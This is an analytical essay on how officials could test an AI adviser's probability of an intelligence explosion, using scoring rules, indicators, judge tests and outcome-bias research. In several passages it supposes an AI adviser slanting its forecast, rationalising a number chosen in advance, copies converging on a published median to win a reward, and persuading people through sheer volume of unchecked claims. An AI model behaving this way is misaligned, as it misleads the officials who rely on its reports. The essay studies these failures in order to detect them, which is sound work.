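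This solution relies on a rule that everyone loses the prize if one person dissents. Under the median rule, which Karger and colleagues recommend for real use, one honest forecaster like Anna has little influence. If the other eleven people on her team say 0.05, the median is 0.05 whatever she says. Honest forecasters would need to make up about half of each team, or at least the other team would have to believe that they do. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post from 2021, explains that if a tournament has many poor forecasters, the good ones will predict the poor answer and everyone will converge on it. The remedy is to recruit only people with strong records and to make sure they all know that the others have strong records too.

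### Caring about the truth as well as the prize

Karger and colleagues also give a more general model. Each forecaster pays for research and receives an estimate of the true value θ. The estimate is right on average, and more research makes it more precise. A forecaster who reports f loses α(f − θ)² for missing the truth and π(f − f̄)² for missing the others' average, f̄. Here α measures how much the forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake, and π is the size of the prize. The best report is

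f = (α × own estimate of θ + π × expected f̄) / (α + π).

If the other forecasters answer honestly, a forecaster's best guess of their average answer is the same as the forecaster's own estimate of the truth, so each forecaster does best by answering honestly too. A larger prize also gives forecasters more reason to do research.

In this model, false answers are ruled out only if α is greater than zero, meaning that forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. Suppose a forecaster expects everyone else to add 10 percentage points to their honest estimates. If α is 1 and π is 9, the forecaster's best reply is to add 9 points. If the others work this out, they will expect 9 and add 8.1, and the exaggeration will keep shrinking towards zero. If α is zero, the best reply is to add the full 10, so the exaggeration can last indefinitely.

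The model also assumes that forecasters' errors are independent. If they have all read the same mistaken report and every estimate is 10 points too low, they will converge on the wrong number and still receive their prizes.

Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using what only they know. Karger and colleagues imagine a forecaster who finds a useful article in an uncommon language. If the other team hasn't seen it, using it will hurt the forecaster's score. They propose using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. Whoever finds it must then persuade the team, because one informed member won't move the median much. This solution works better for a published article than for an original argument about intelligence explosions, which perhaps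 nobody else will think of.

Two friends on opposite teams could also agree on a number and skip the research. Organisers can make this harder by hiding who is on which team and by using more than two teams.

### A test on questions that resolved

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues compared reciprocal scoring with ordinary scoring in a preregistered experiment. They recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers. The participants answered ten questions asking for forecasts for 30 June, on subjects such as Covid cases, the weather, oil and share prices, and earthquakes. They gave a median estimate and four other percentiles for each quantity.

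The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups and gave a separate group of 17 superforecasters the same questions. In the table, a score of zero means an error equal to the control group's average, and lower scores mean greater accuracy.

| Group | People | What the $100 prizes depended on | Median score, central estimates | Median score, all percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
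| Control | 433 | Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Ordinary scoring | 423 | Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | Closeness to the outcome | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On central estimates, reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. On all five percentiles, ordinary scoring did slightly better (p = 0.03). The study could also have missed a modest difference on central estimates, because each group's standard error is about 0.05. A true gap of 0.1, about half of ordinary scoring's advantage over no scoring, might well not have been significant.

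The participants in the reciprocal group seem to have researched the questions, as they are supposed to under this method, instead of guessing what superforecasters are like. Their median estimate for the number of earthquakes was 133, close to the ordinary group's 130 but far from the superforecasters' 180.

But this experiment scored participants against superforecasters, and not the reverse. The superforecasters were trying to match reality, so the truth still influenced the participants' target. The experiment shows that people try about as hard when they expect to be compared with good forecasters as when they expect to be compared with the facts, but it didn't test what happens when two groups have only each other to match, as they would on E.

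### Ranking Covid policies

In the second study, two teams predicted each other's answers. In the summer of 2020, about two dozen people with excellent forecasting records spent two weeks estimating American deaths from Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021. They also estimated how many people would die under each of 11 policies, such as a mask mandate, and under two combinations of policies. Most of these estimates were for options that were not adopted, so nobody could check them.

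Karger and colleagues asked what would happen if the government imposed each policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. They avoided the more obvious question of how many people will die if there is a mask mandate, which is misleading because governments are more likely to impose mandates when a pandemic is severe. A forecaster who thinks masks save lives could still expect more deaths in the futures with a mandate. An adviser could be misled in the same way about the emergency programme, because a government is more likely to launch one when an explosion looks close.

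The two teams' rankings of the policies by lives saved had a correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021, where 1 means identical rankings. Both figures come from the teams' median estimates, and agreement was weaker for the more extreme scenarios. The forecasters expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives in 2020, about 48,000. Their separate estimates for the three policies add up to about 65,000, so they evidently thought the benefits overlapped. They expected a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to save no lives that year.

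However, the forecasters were badly wrong about the number of deaths, the only thing anyone could check. Their median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, and the actual number was nearly 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 and gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. They may still have ranked the policies correctly, but the study shows that forecasters chosen for their skill and paid to match each other can share a large error.

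Later research gives mixed support to the forecasters' ranking. A study of European regions found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, as the forecasters had predicted. Other studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order they asked about was stricter than most real ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, the ranking looked roughly right when compared with a leading paper, but this wouldn't prove much, because the forecasters could have found the same paper and reported its results. Two teams that both relied on that paper would also agree with each other.

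In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said their answers sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. All seven said they had treated their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. This departure from honesty is small, but it could move both teams towards a false answer.

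### Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring penalises unusual answers, but Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, can reward a minority for giving them. People give their own answer and estimate the share of others who will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted.

With two or more possible answers, someone who chooses answer k scores

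log(x_k / y_k) + Σ x_j log(p_j / x_j),

where x is the actual share giving an answer, y is the average prediction of that share (a geometric mean), and p is the person's own prediction. The first part rewards a surprisingly common answer. The second part rewards accurate predictions, and is at most zero.

Suppose many AI researchers each privately test whether an AI system can improve its own training, and a government asks them whether their results were worrying. If an intelligence explosion is near, 40% of them will have seen a worrying result, compared with 10% if it isn't. Everyone knows these figures and starts out thinking the two cases are equally likely.

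A researcher who saw a worrying result now thinks there is an 80% chance that an explosion is near, and so predicts that 34% of researchers will say yes (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%). A researcher who saw nothing worrying puts the chance at 40% and predicts 22%. If everyone is honest, the first part of the score is as follows.

| | Explosion near | Explosion not near |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 40% | 10% |
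| Average prediction of that share | 26% | 23% |
| Score for saying yes | +0.42 | −0.83 |
| Score for saying no | −0.20 | +0.16 |

A researcher with a worrying result expects to score 0.8 × 0.42 − 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.17 by saying yes, and −0.12 by saying no. A researcher without one expects −0.33 from yes and 0.02 from no. Both expect to score higher by telling the truth. Researchers with worrying results expect to be outnumbered, so a rule that rewarded agreement with the majority would instead have encouraged them to say no.

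The method needs a large group, so that no single answer affects the totals. People must also agree on how common each result would be in each case, and their results must be independent once we know which case is real. Even then, honesty is only one of the possible equilibria. If everyone swapped yes and no in both their answers and their predictions, the scores would be the same.

Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study of online surveys in which the method made people more honest, but an honest answer can still be wrong. In the example, the answers are informative because worrying results are more common when an explosion is near. If the researchers' tests had nothing to do with explosions, the method would still reward them for reporting the results truthfully.

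### Predicting others in the 2022 tournament

The organisers of the 2022 tournament on existential risk paid bonuses partly for predicting other participants' forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants who predicted others best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The median superforecaster put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the top fifth of superforecasters at predicting others put it at about 0.09%.

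One explanation is that predicting others takes good judgment. A forecaster has to understand the arguments on both sides and estimate how much each will persuade people, and those skills should also help with the question itself. If so, the lower numbers should get more weight.

But people also tend to assume that others think as they do, and this could produce the same result without any special insight. Suppose the median forecast of extinction risk is 1%, and everyone's guess at that median is halfway between it and their own forecast. Someone who believes the risk is 0.2% will guess 0.6% and miss by 0.4 percentage points. Someone who believes it is 20% will guess 10.5% and miss by 9.5 points. The people with low estimates look much better at predicting others only because the median is low.

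The later account of the tournament by Karger and colleagues fits this explanation, reporting that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. They may also have based their guesses on the people they knew, since many of the experts had links to a movement in which such worries are common.

The tournament's resolved questions also don't support the explanation that participants who predicted others well gave lower estimates because they were more accurate in general. If that were so, the Forecasting Research Institute should probably have found a link between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk, but it found none. A more direct test would check whether participants who predicted others well were also more accurate on the resolved questions.

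Another useful test would measure how well participants predicted each other's answers on a neutral subject, such as the price of hydrogen. If the best predictors on that subject also gave lower estimates of AI risk, the halfway effect couldn't easily explain the link. Until someone reports such a result, the 2022 finding is only a weak reason to lower the adviser's estimate of 0.30.

### When the forecasters are AI systems

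A government could run reciprocal scoring with AI systems at little cost. The simplest version, with copies of its adviser on two teams, would be worthless. If every copy gives E a probability of 0.30, the teams' medians match and every copy gets a perfect score. Copies of a slanted adviser that all give 0.52 would score just as well. Keeping the teams apart wouldn't help, because copies of one model can reach the same number without communicating.

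Bayesian truth serum fails in a different way. If all the copies say yes and predict that everyone will say yes, each scores log(1/1) = 0. That score doesn't look like success, but it also doesn't show whether yes was honest or correct.

Using different models would help, but their errors may still not be independent, because they were trained on many of the same books, papers and forum posts. Published survey medians also make it easy for models to agree. A model could get the median from its training data or a web search, predict that the others have it too, and repeat it without analyzing the question.

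An experiment could show how strong this temptation is. In September 2026, four models gave widely different forecasts of the risk of AI catastrophes by 2050, for which the expert median was 2%. Researchers could ask such models the same questions again, telling some copies that they will be scored against the outcome and others that they will be scored on how well they match the other models. If the second group's answers clustered around 2%, the models would be converging on the published figure. Repeating the test on a question with no published median would show whether they could still agree.

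The effect could be worse if a developer trained AI models with reciprocal scoring, because training may reinforce any habit that makes their answers match. The models might learn to output 10% for every question that nobody can score. In Karger and colleagues' theoretical model, forecasters who care only about the prize can sustain any shared exaggeration. We don't know whether AI systems have anything like a separate concern for the truth, and training them only to match others would not instill one.

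Giving the systems different evidence could make their agreement more informative. An organiser could divide reports on chips, research staff and AI experiments at random among copies of a model, switch off web search, and ask each copy to predict the median answer from copies that had read other reports. Each copy would have to infer from its own reports what the world is like, and from that what the others have probably read. This would restore some of the independence the method needs, but it would not correct a mistake in how the model reasons, because every copy would make the same mistake.

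Another option is to ask the adviser to predict the unpublished forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, as in the 2021 experiment. This would show whether it understands how skilled people think about E. But an adviser that knew better than the panel would lose points for giving its own forecast, and superforecasters have underestimated AI progress before.

In their 2022 plan for forecasting tournaments, Karger and colleagues recommend trusting scores for predicting other forecasters only if those scores prove useful, for example by predicting measurable events. They also suggest pairing each long-run question with one about what the other forecasters will say. A government could do the same on questions that resolve within months, asking several AI systems for their own forecasts and for predictions of the others' median forecast. It could then check whether the systems that predict the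 others best also have the best Brier scores, and how often a system was right when its own forecast differed from the median it predicted for the others.

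## Checking the reasoning behind a forecast

An adviser that gives an explosion a 40% chance after full automation must have some view of what would happen in between. If it writes that view down, the government can check parts of it long before 2030. Some claims will be about the present, such as how much AI already speeds up research, and these can be measured. Others will be about indicators, observable events whose outcomes will be known early and should shift the forecast. The rest is judgement, and an official should know how much of the 40% depends on it.

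### Taking P(E given A) apart

Whether the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion keeps accelerating depends on how much AI adds to research, whether computing power limits progress, and how quickly improvements become harder to find.

| Question | What someone can check now | What could resolve soon | What remains judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does AI speed up research? | Which research tasks AI completes inside the laboratories | Whether an outside audit in 2027 finds a bigger speed-up than in 2026 | Whether AI will master the work it now does badly |
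| Does computing power limit progress? | How much of it goes on experiments | A trial that gives research teams different amounts of it | Whether AI could learn as much from fewer experiments |
| Do returns to research effort hold up? | How fast the computing power needed for a given result has fallen | Whether it falls as fast for the newest models | Whether past returns would apply to much faster research |

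An adviser could also choose its number first and write the reasons afterwards. To test for this, an official could open a new conversation and tell the adviser to assume that computing power strictly limits progress. If its forecast stays near 0.40, its original paragraph about computing power had little effect on the number.

### Does the feedback loop sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or computing power. Their condition is:

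return to research × research effort gained from better AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The forecast measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality, past trends suggest that a laboratory with the same computers could train a model that scores about 4.5 points higher.

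The next step is to estimate how much those points add to research effort. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive, though Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is very likely too high. Over roughly the period in which that gain appeared, Anthropic's models rose 16 points, so each point added about 9%. At that rate, 4.5 points add about 48% to research effort. But judging by past returns, effort must double for the next halving to arrive as quickly as the last one, which would take about 15% per point. On these figures the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, although Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

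Changing one input could reverse that result. The calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but the paper also lists an estimate of tenfold growth. If only that figure changes, effort would need to grow by just 39% for each doubling of efficiency, so 48% would be enough. An adviser can therefore reach either conclusion by choosing its estimate, so an official should ask which one it used.

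In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) distinguishes AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the laboratory gets more automated researchers, but they all end up waiting for people to finish the tasks that AI can't do. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks. An intelligence explosion requires the returns on both to exceed 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles what it produces.

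Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop as it has been since early 2025, while people still do much of the research. Tadepalli calculates what happens in the long run, as AI takes over almost all of the research, so his results don't contradict theirs.

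Using the 49% as P(E), or even as P(E given A), would be a mistake because it has no date attached and so covers explosions that begin well after 2030. Tadepalli also omits the possibility that a shortage of computing power for training or experiments stops the process.

A shortage of computing power could be decisive. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimate how well research labour can replace computing power. In their main model, labour replaces it well, so a large supply of AI researchers could sustain progress on a fixed stock of chips. Their alternative model accounts for the rising demands of experiments on the largest systems, and in that model the extra researchers achieve little without more chips. An adviser that cites only one of these results gives an incomplete account of the paper. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an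 experiment that gives teams random amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

The evidence on returns has a similar weakness. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates come from years when computing power was also growing fast. Some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates too high. Economists have also tested models of this kind only against growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than an explosion.

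### What the laboratories report about themselves

Much of the evidence on how far AI speeds up research comes from companies that sell AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are self-reported estimates, and they vary widely by type of work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. An adviser that cites the 46% figure as evidence that "AI can already do half of AI research" is greatly overstating a result that covers only tasks of two to four hours.

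OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of their team's staff. These answers show how much the researchers value the agents, but people can be wrong about what makes them productive.

METR provides a partial outside check. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported in November 2026 that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop). METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that estimate, and METR concedes that readers have to rely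 on its judgement more than they should.

People already interpret the report differently. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

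Even a confirmed doubling in the speed of progress wouldn't show that the loop sustains itself. Suppose each improvement makes AI good enough at research to produce another improvement half as large. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so progress runs at twice the speed it would have without the loop. But the feedback strength is ½, well below the threshold of 1 for a self-sustaining loop, and progress would slow down if the company stopped adding chips and staff. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of research, and finds that a loop can also pass the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate.

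It is harder to tell whether something will soon get in the way. METR found no conclusive evidence of major obstacles over the next year, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report. METR also said that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the key stages of training entirely on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's report to mean that there is no clear bottleneck, but he also complains about the redactions. The public version leaves out the analysis of bottlenecks, so an adviser that repeats "no bottlenecks" is relying on an argument that outsiders can't check.

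### How far an indicator would move the forecast

An indicator is useful if the forecast would differ depending on whether it occurs. Take the first repair of the adviser's numbers, in which P(E) is 0.21. Let I be the statement "by the end of 2027, an outside audit finds a leading laboratory improving its AI at least four times as fast as before October 2025". Suppose the adviser gives I a 30% chance and expects to see it in 70% of the futures that contain an explosion. These numbers are invented, like the others. Then:

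P(E given I) = 0.21 × 0.70 / 0.30 = 0.49

P(E given not I) = 0.21 × 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.09

The two results must average to the starting probability, as in the expected-evidence check:

0.30 × 0.49 + 0.70 × 0.09 = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21

If a dramatic audit would raise a forecast, an ordinary one must lower it at least a little. An adviser might easily miss this and say that a dramatic audit would raise its forecast from 0.21 to 0.49 but an ordinary one would leave it unchanged.

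The table compares I with two other possible indicators. The last column shows how much of the uncertainty about E each one would resolve on average. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest for a 50% forecast and zero for a certain one:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

| Event by the end of 2027 | Chance | P(E) if it happens | P(E) if it doesn't | Uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
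| An audit finds progress at four times the old pace | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 18% |
| An AI system builds a better successor with no human help | 1% | 0.90 | 0.203 | 2% |
| A laboratory announces that AI writes nearly all its code | 95% | 0.215 | 0.115 | 0.3% |

The successor would be the most dramatic news, but the adviser thinks it unlikely, so the forecast will probably end 2027 almost where it began. The announcement about code is nearly certain and would change the forecast little. A good indicator has a real chance of both happening and not happening, and is much more common in futures with an explosion than in those without one. It must also be visible to outsiders and hard for a laboratory to produce for show.

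Tadepalli's simulations suggest that the rate of efficiency progress is the most useful input to check. Knowing only that rate would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while knowing all the other inputs together would resolve 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten, so a government could ask laboratories for data on it.

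When indicator I resolves, the adviser's 30% gets a Brier score, but its 0.49 doesn't. Another adviser might agree that I has a 30% chance and still think an explosion would be very unlikely afterwards. Scoring forecasts of indicators can build a record on the steps of an argument, but the link from the last indicator to E remains a judgement.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find good indicators systematically. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about human extinction from AI by 2100. Each named events, usually at several dates, that would change their estimate, and said by how much. Their answers form a tree that starts from today's probability of extinction, branches on whether each event happens, and ends each branch with a different probability.

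The researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions with precise criteria. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about extinction from AI, spent about a minute on each. The researchers then chose 13 questions for closer study, at about 20 minutes each. They also checked the answers for coherence. Forecasters had to reconsider if their P(indicator) × P(extinction given indicator) exceeded their total estimate of the risk.

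On average, the new questions resolving by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites (p = 0.025). This comparison is somewhat biased in the method's favor, because the same eight people had helped to filter the new questions, while the researchers chose the website questions for popularity.

Even the best indicators would resolve little of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The top one, in which AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, would remove about 6% of it. The next was a "warning shot" in which AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. It would remove under 4%. The most informative popular question would remove only 0.28%. The top two indicators are also disasters themselves, so a government that waited for one before acting would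 act too late.

The warning shot would multiply the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk by about 13 on average, and a separate group of worried experts' estimate by about two. But the experts started at 17% and the superforecasters at 0.25%, so their estimates would still be far apart. Opinions also differed within the groups. For every question, at least one person would have learned little or nothing from the answer, and some of the highest scores came from a few people who expected to learn a lot.

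All of this measures how much people expect to change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking whether they do, as the questions resolve in 2030. A government could check an AI adviser sooner by recording the 0.49 and the 0.09 now and asking again after the audit. The new forecast needn't match exactly, because other things will have happened too. But if it hasn't moved, the adviser should be able to explain what offset the news.

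The forum post *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another person's breakdown of a question and filling in one's own probabilities. If two advisers fill in the same breakdown, an official can see which step they disagree about.

### Keeping the calculation out of the prose

In a long written argument, an adviser can slip from "plausible" to "likely" between paragraphs and then give a number that follows from neither. *From Checker to Forecaster* (Manchuliantsau, July 2026) proposes a way to prevent this when an AI system recommends a strategy and nobody will know for years whether it was right. In his system, RouteCast, the AI lays out a route as a series of steps in a fixed format. Each step specifies who must do what and by what means, what evidence supports it, what counts as success, and what result should end the attempt.

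Ordinary computer code then does the calculation, and the AI's prose can't change the answer. The code takes a starting probability for each step from a table of similar cases and raises or lowers it by at most half, depending on the evidence. It then works out the value of the route, where c is the cost of a step, p its chance of success and V the value of reaching the end:

value = −c₁ + p₁(−c₂ + p₂(… + pₙV))

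Suppose a trial costs 1 and has a 50% chance of working. If it works, a full programme would cost 10 and have a 40% chance of achieving something worth 100. The expected value of the route is −1 + 0.5 × (−10 + 0.4 × 100) = 14. RouteCast also identifies the step whose uncertainty matters most for what follows, so that it can be tested next.

Manchuliantsau tested the method on 21 start-ups from 2012 to 2014, of which six succeeded. He measured how often each scorer ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 50% is chance. The figure was 76% for RouteCast's overall score and 70% for a simple formula. With so few companies, the 95% interval for RouteCast runs from 47% to 98%, which includes chance.

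Breaking the cases into steps, the part of the idea most relevant here, didn't help. The step-by-step version ranked the companies less well than the overall score, though the difference could be chance. Multiplying the steps' probabilities did worse still, at 33%, partly because ambitious plans have more steps and every extra step lowers the product. An adviser could similarly make an explosion look unlikely by describing the path to it in enough detail.

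The opposite trick, leaving out a step, also works. If the AI omits the full programme in the example, the programme's cost and risk disappear, and the value rises from 14 to 49. An adviser that goes straight from automated research to an explosion, without mentioning computing power, makes a similar omission. Manchuliantsau says code can detect such gaps but leaves the full treatment to another paper.

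He is developing a commercial version and acknowledges that the pilot doesn't show whether the probabilities are well calibrated, whether adjusting for evidence improves them, whether people who use the system decide better, or whether it works outside venture investing. Using it for E is also a problem because the code needs starting probabilities from similar cases, and there are no cases similar to an intelligence explosion. The format would still be useful because an official could see which probabilities the adviser had to make up.

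### Why a persuasive argument can pass for a good one

Some steps will always be a matter of judgement, so a government may ask people or other AI systems to rate the argument as a whole. The models that reviewed one another's AGI forecasts did this, and gave top marks to the forecast with the highest probability. Judges may reward whatever makes an argument convincing, even if it is unsound.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this can happen. In the study's main experiments, AI systems and people tried to change participants' minds about British political issues in text conversations. The AI systems beat every group of people they faced, including elite debaters, whom they beat by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement.

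Much of the AI systems' advantage came from writing more. They wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants also rated its arguments about 12 points weaker. It was still arguing for the same positions, so how strong its case seemed depended partly on how much it could write.

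Across the groups in the study, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

The participants were online volunteers who chatted for about 14 minutes, and officials with time to check a memo should do better. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. But the study should still make a government worry about long, confident memos on an intelligence explosion that are full of figures few readers can check. Two obvious precautions are a word limit and having someone else check the factual claims before anyone rates the argument.

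### Blind rating, opposing advisers and planted errors

In a blind rating, the judge doesn't know who wrote the argument. Manchuliantsau's pilot offers some evidence that hiding identities matters, though its sample is too small to be sure. An AI judge ranked a success above a failure 68% of the time when it couldn't see the companies' names and 76% when it could, perhaps because it recognised some of them and knew what had become of them. Nobody knows the outcome of E, but a judge could still defer to a famous developer or favour a number it already believes. To check whether judges are rating the conclusion instead of the reasoning, the government could give different judges the same argument with either 0.05 or 0.30 as its conclusion and compare the marks.

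Opposing advisers can find gaps that a single adviser has no reason to mention. One argues that 0.30 is too high and the other that it is too low, with the same word limit so that neither wins by writing more. The nearest evidence comes from debates between people. After debate in the 2022 tournament changed few minds about AI risk, the institute that ran it brought sceptics and worried experts together again to look for events that would change their forecasts. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that theoretical arguments generally didn't persuade the sceptics, but real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would. The worried group would be reassured if years passed without such demonstrations. So the government should probably expect a debate to produce better indicators, and be wary of assuming that the more convincing side is more accurate.

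One way to test a judge is to plant errors in the material it reviews. Suppose an official prepares 40 short memos about AI progress and puts one serious mistake in each of 20. A judge that rejects 16 of the faulty memos and 3 of the sound ones is reading carefully, while one that rejects 11 faulty and 9 sound memos is close to guessing. The adviser's original four numbers, which were inconsistent, would make a good planted error. Participants in the persuasion study barely noticed false claims even when the conversation contained many of them, which is a reason to run such a test before trusting any judge.

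A good result shows that the judge can catch the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant. The official can plant a wrong sum or a misquoted study, but not a wrong assumption about how returns to research will change once AI does the work, because nobody yet knows which assumption is wrong.

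## Judging the recommendation as well as the forecast

Even a judge who catches every error in the adviser's argument about E still has to check whether an emergency programme follows from it. The recommendation also depends on what the programme costs, how much harm it would prevent and what else the government could do. Officials can examine all of this now, and they have reason to do so before the outcome is known, because people judge a decision differently once they know how it turned out.

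### Outcome bias

A good decision can end badly because its outcome is uncertain. Suppose the chance of an explosion really is 30% and the programme is worth its cost at that probability. There is still a 70% chance that no explosion happens and the money looks wasted.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result is no evidence of how good the thinking was. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

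The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the students had the same information about the risks in both cases. Across seven pairs of such cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 on average (p < 0.001).

Each student rated both versions, and many remembered and repeated their first answer, which probably made the effect smaller. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. Success raised the ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, depending on whether the patient or the physician had made the decision.

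Most people seem to agree that the outcome shouldn't affect how a decision is judged. Baron and Hershey asked their last eight students, and seven agreed, but those seven still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. In the replication, the effect was 0.64 standard deviations among people who said outcomes should be ignored. A government therefore can't rely on telling a review panel to disregard what happened.

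When people judge a decision, they even count the result of the option not taken. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 40 people rated a man's choice between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300 on a scale from −30 to 30. When he took the $200, they rated his decision 15.1 on average if he learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if he learned that it would have won. If an explosion follows a decision not to launch the programme, critics will probably judge that decision by what they imagine the programme would have achieved.

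It is sometimes fair to judge a decision by its outcome. Baron and Hershey point out that it is reasonable to suspect a bad decision if all we know is that it ended in disaster. Results can also correct the probabilities used in a series of similar decisions, but E doesn't belong to such a series. The government can reduce the need for guesswork by recording, when the advice is given, the adviser's probabilities, its values and the options it rejected. The outcome will then add almost no evidence about whether the recommendation made sense.

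### When the emergency programme pays

Suppose the programme costs 5 units, and that if an explosion occurs, the programme averts a loss of 20. Take P(E) as the chance of an explosion without the programme. The expected gain from launching is

20 × P(E) − 5,

which is positive when P(E) is above 5/20 = 0.25.

The adviser's stated P(E) of 0.30 gives the programme an expected gain of 1 unit, so the recommendation follows from the forecast. But the adviser's four numbers are inconsistent, and the decision depends on which one is changed to make them consistent. Lowering P(E) to 0.21 gives the programme an expected loss of 0.8 units and reverses the recommendation. Raising P(E given A) to 0.58 instead keeps P(E) at 0.30, so the recommendation stands.

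The recommendation depends on how much of the loss the programme averts, as well as on P(E given A). The calculation assumes that the programme averts all of it. If it averts only half, the expected gain is 10 × P(E) − 5, which is positive only if P(E) is above 0.50.

| Expected gain from launching | P(E) = 0.21 | P(E) = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Programme averts the whole loss | −0.8 | +1.0 |
| Programme averts half the loss | −2.9 | −2.0 |

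If the programme would avert only half the loss, neither repair justifies launching it. P(E given A) would have to reach 0.98 to do so, with the adviser's other numbers unchanged. Even if P(E) is 0.30, the programme has to avert at least 83% of the loss to be worth its cost, which is a lot to expect from a response to something that has never happened.

The share of the loss that the programme would avert therefore deserves the most scrutiny, but the adviser never estimated it. Officials should ask for an estimate before they spend months on P(E given A), which can change the decision only if the programme would be highly effective. An error about effectiveness also leads to a larger loss. Launching a fully effective programme when P(E) is only 0.21 loses 0.8 units on average, while launching a half-effective one loses at least 2 at either probability.

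### How far the inputs can move

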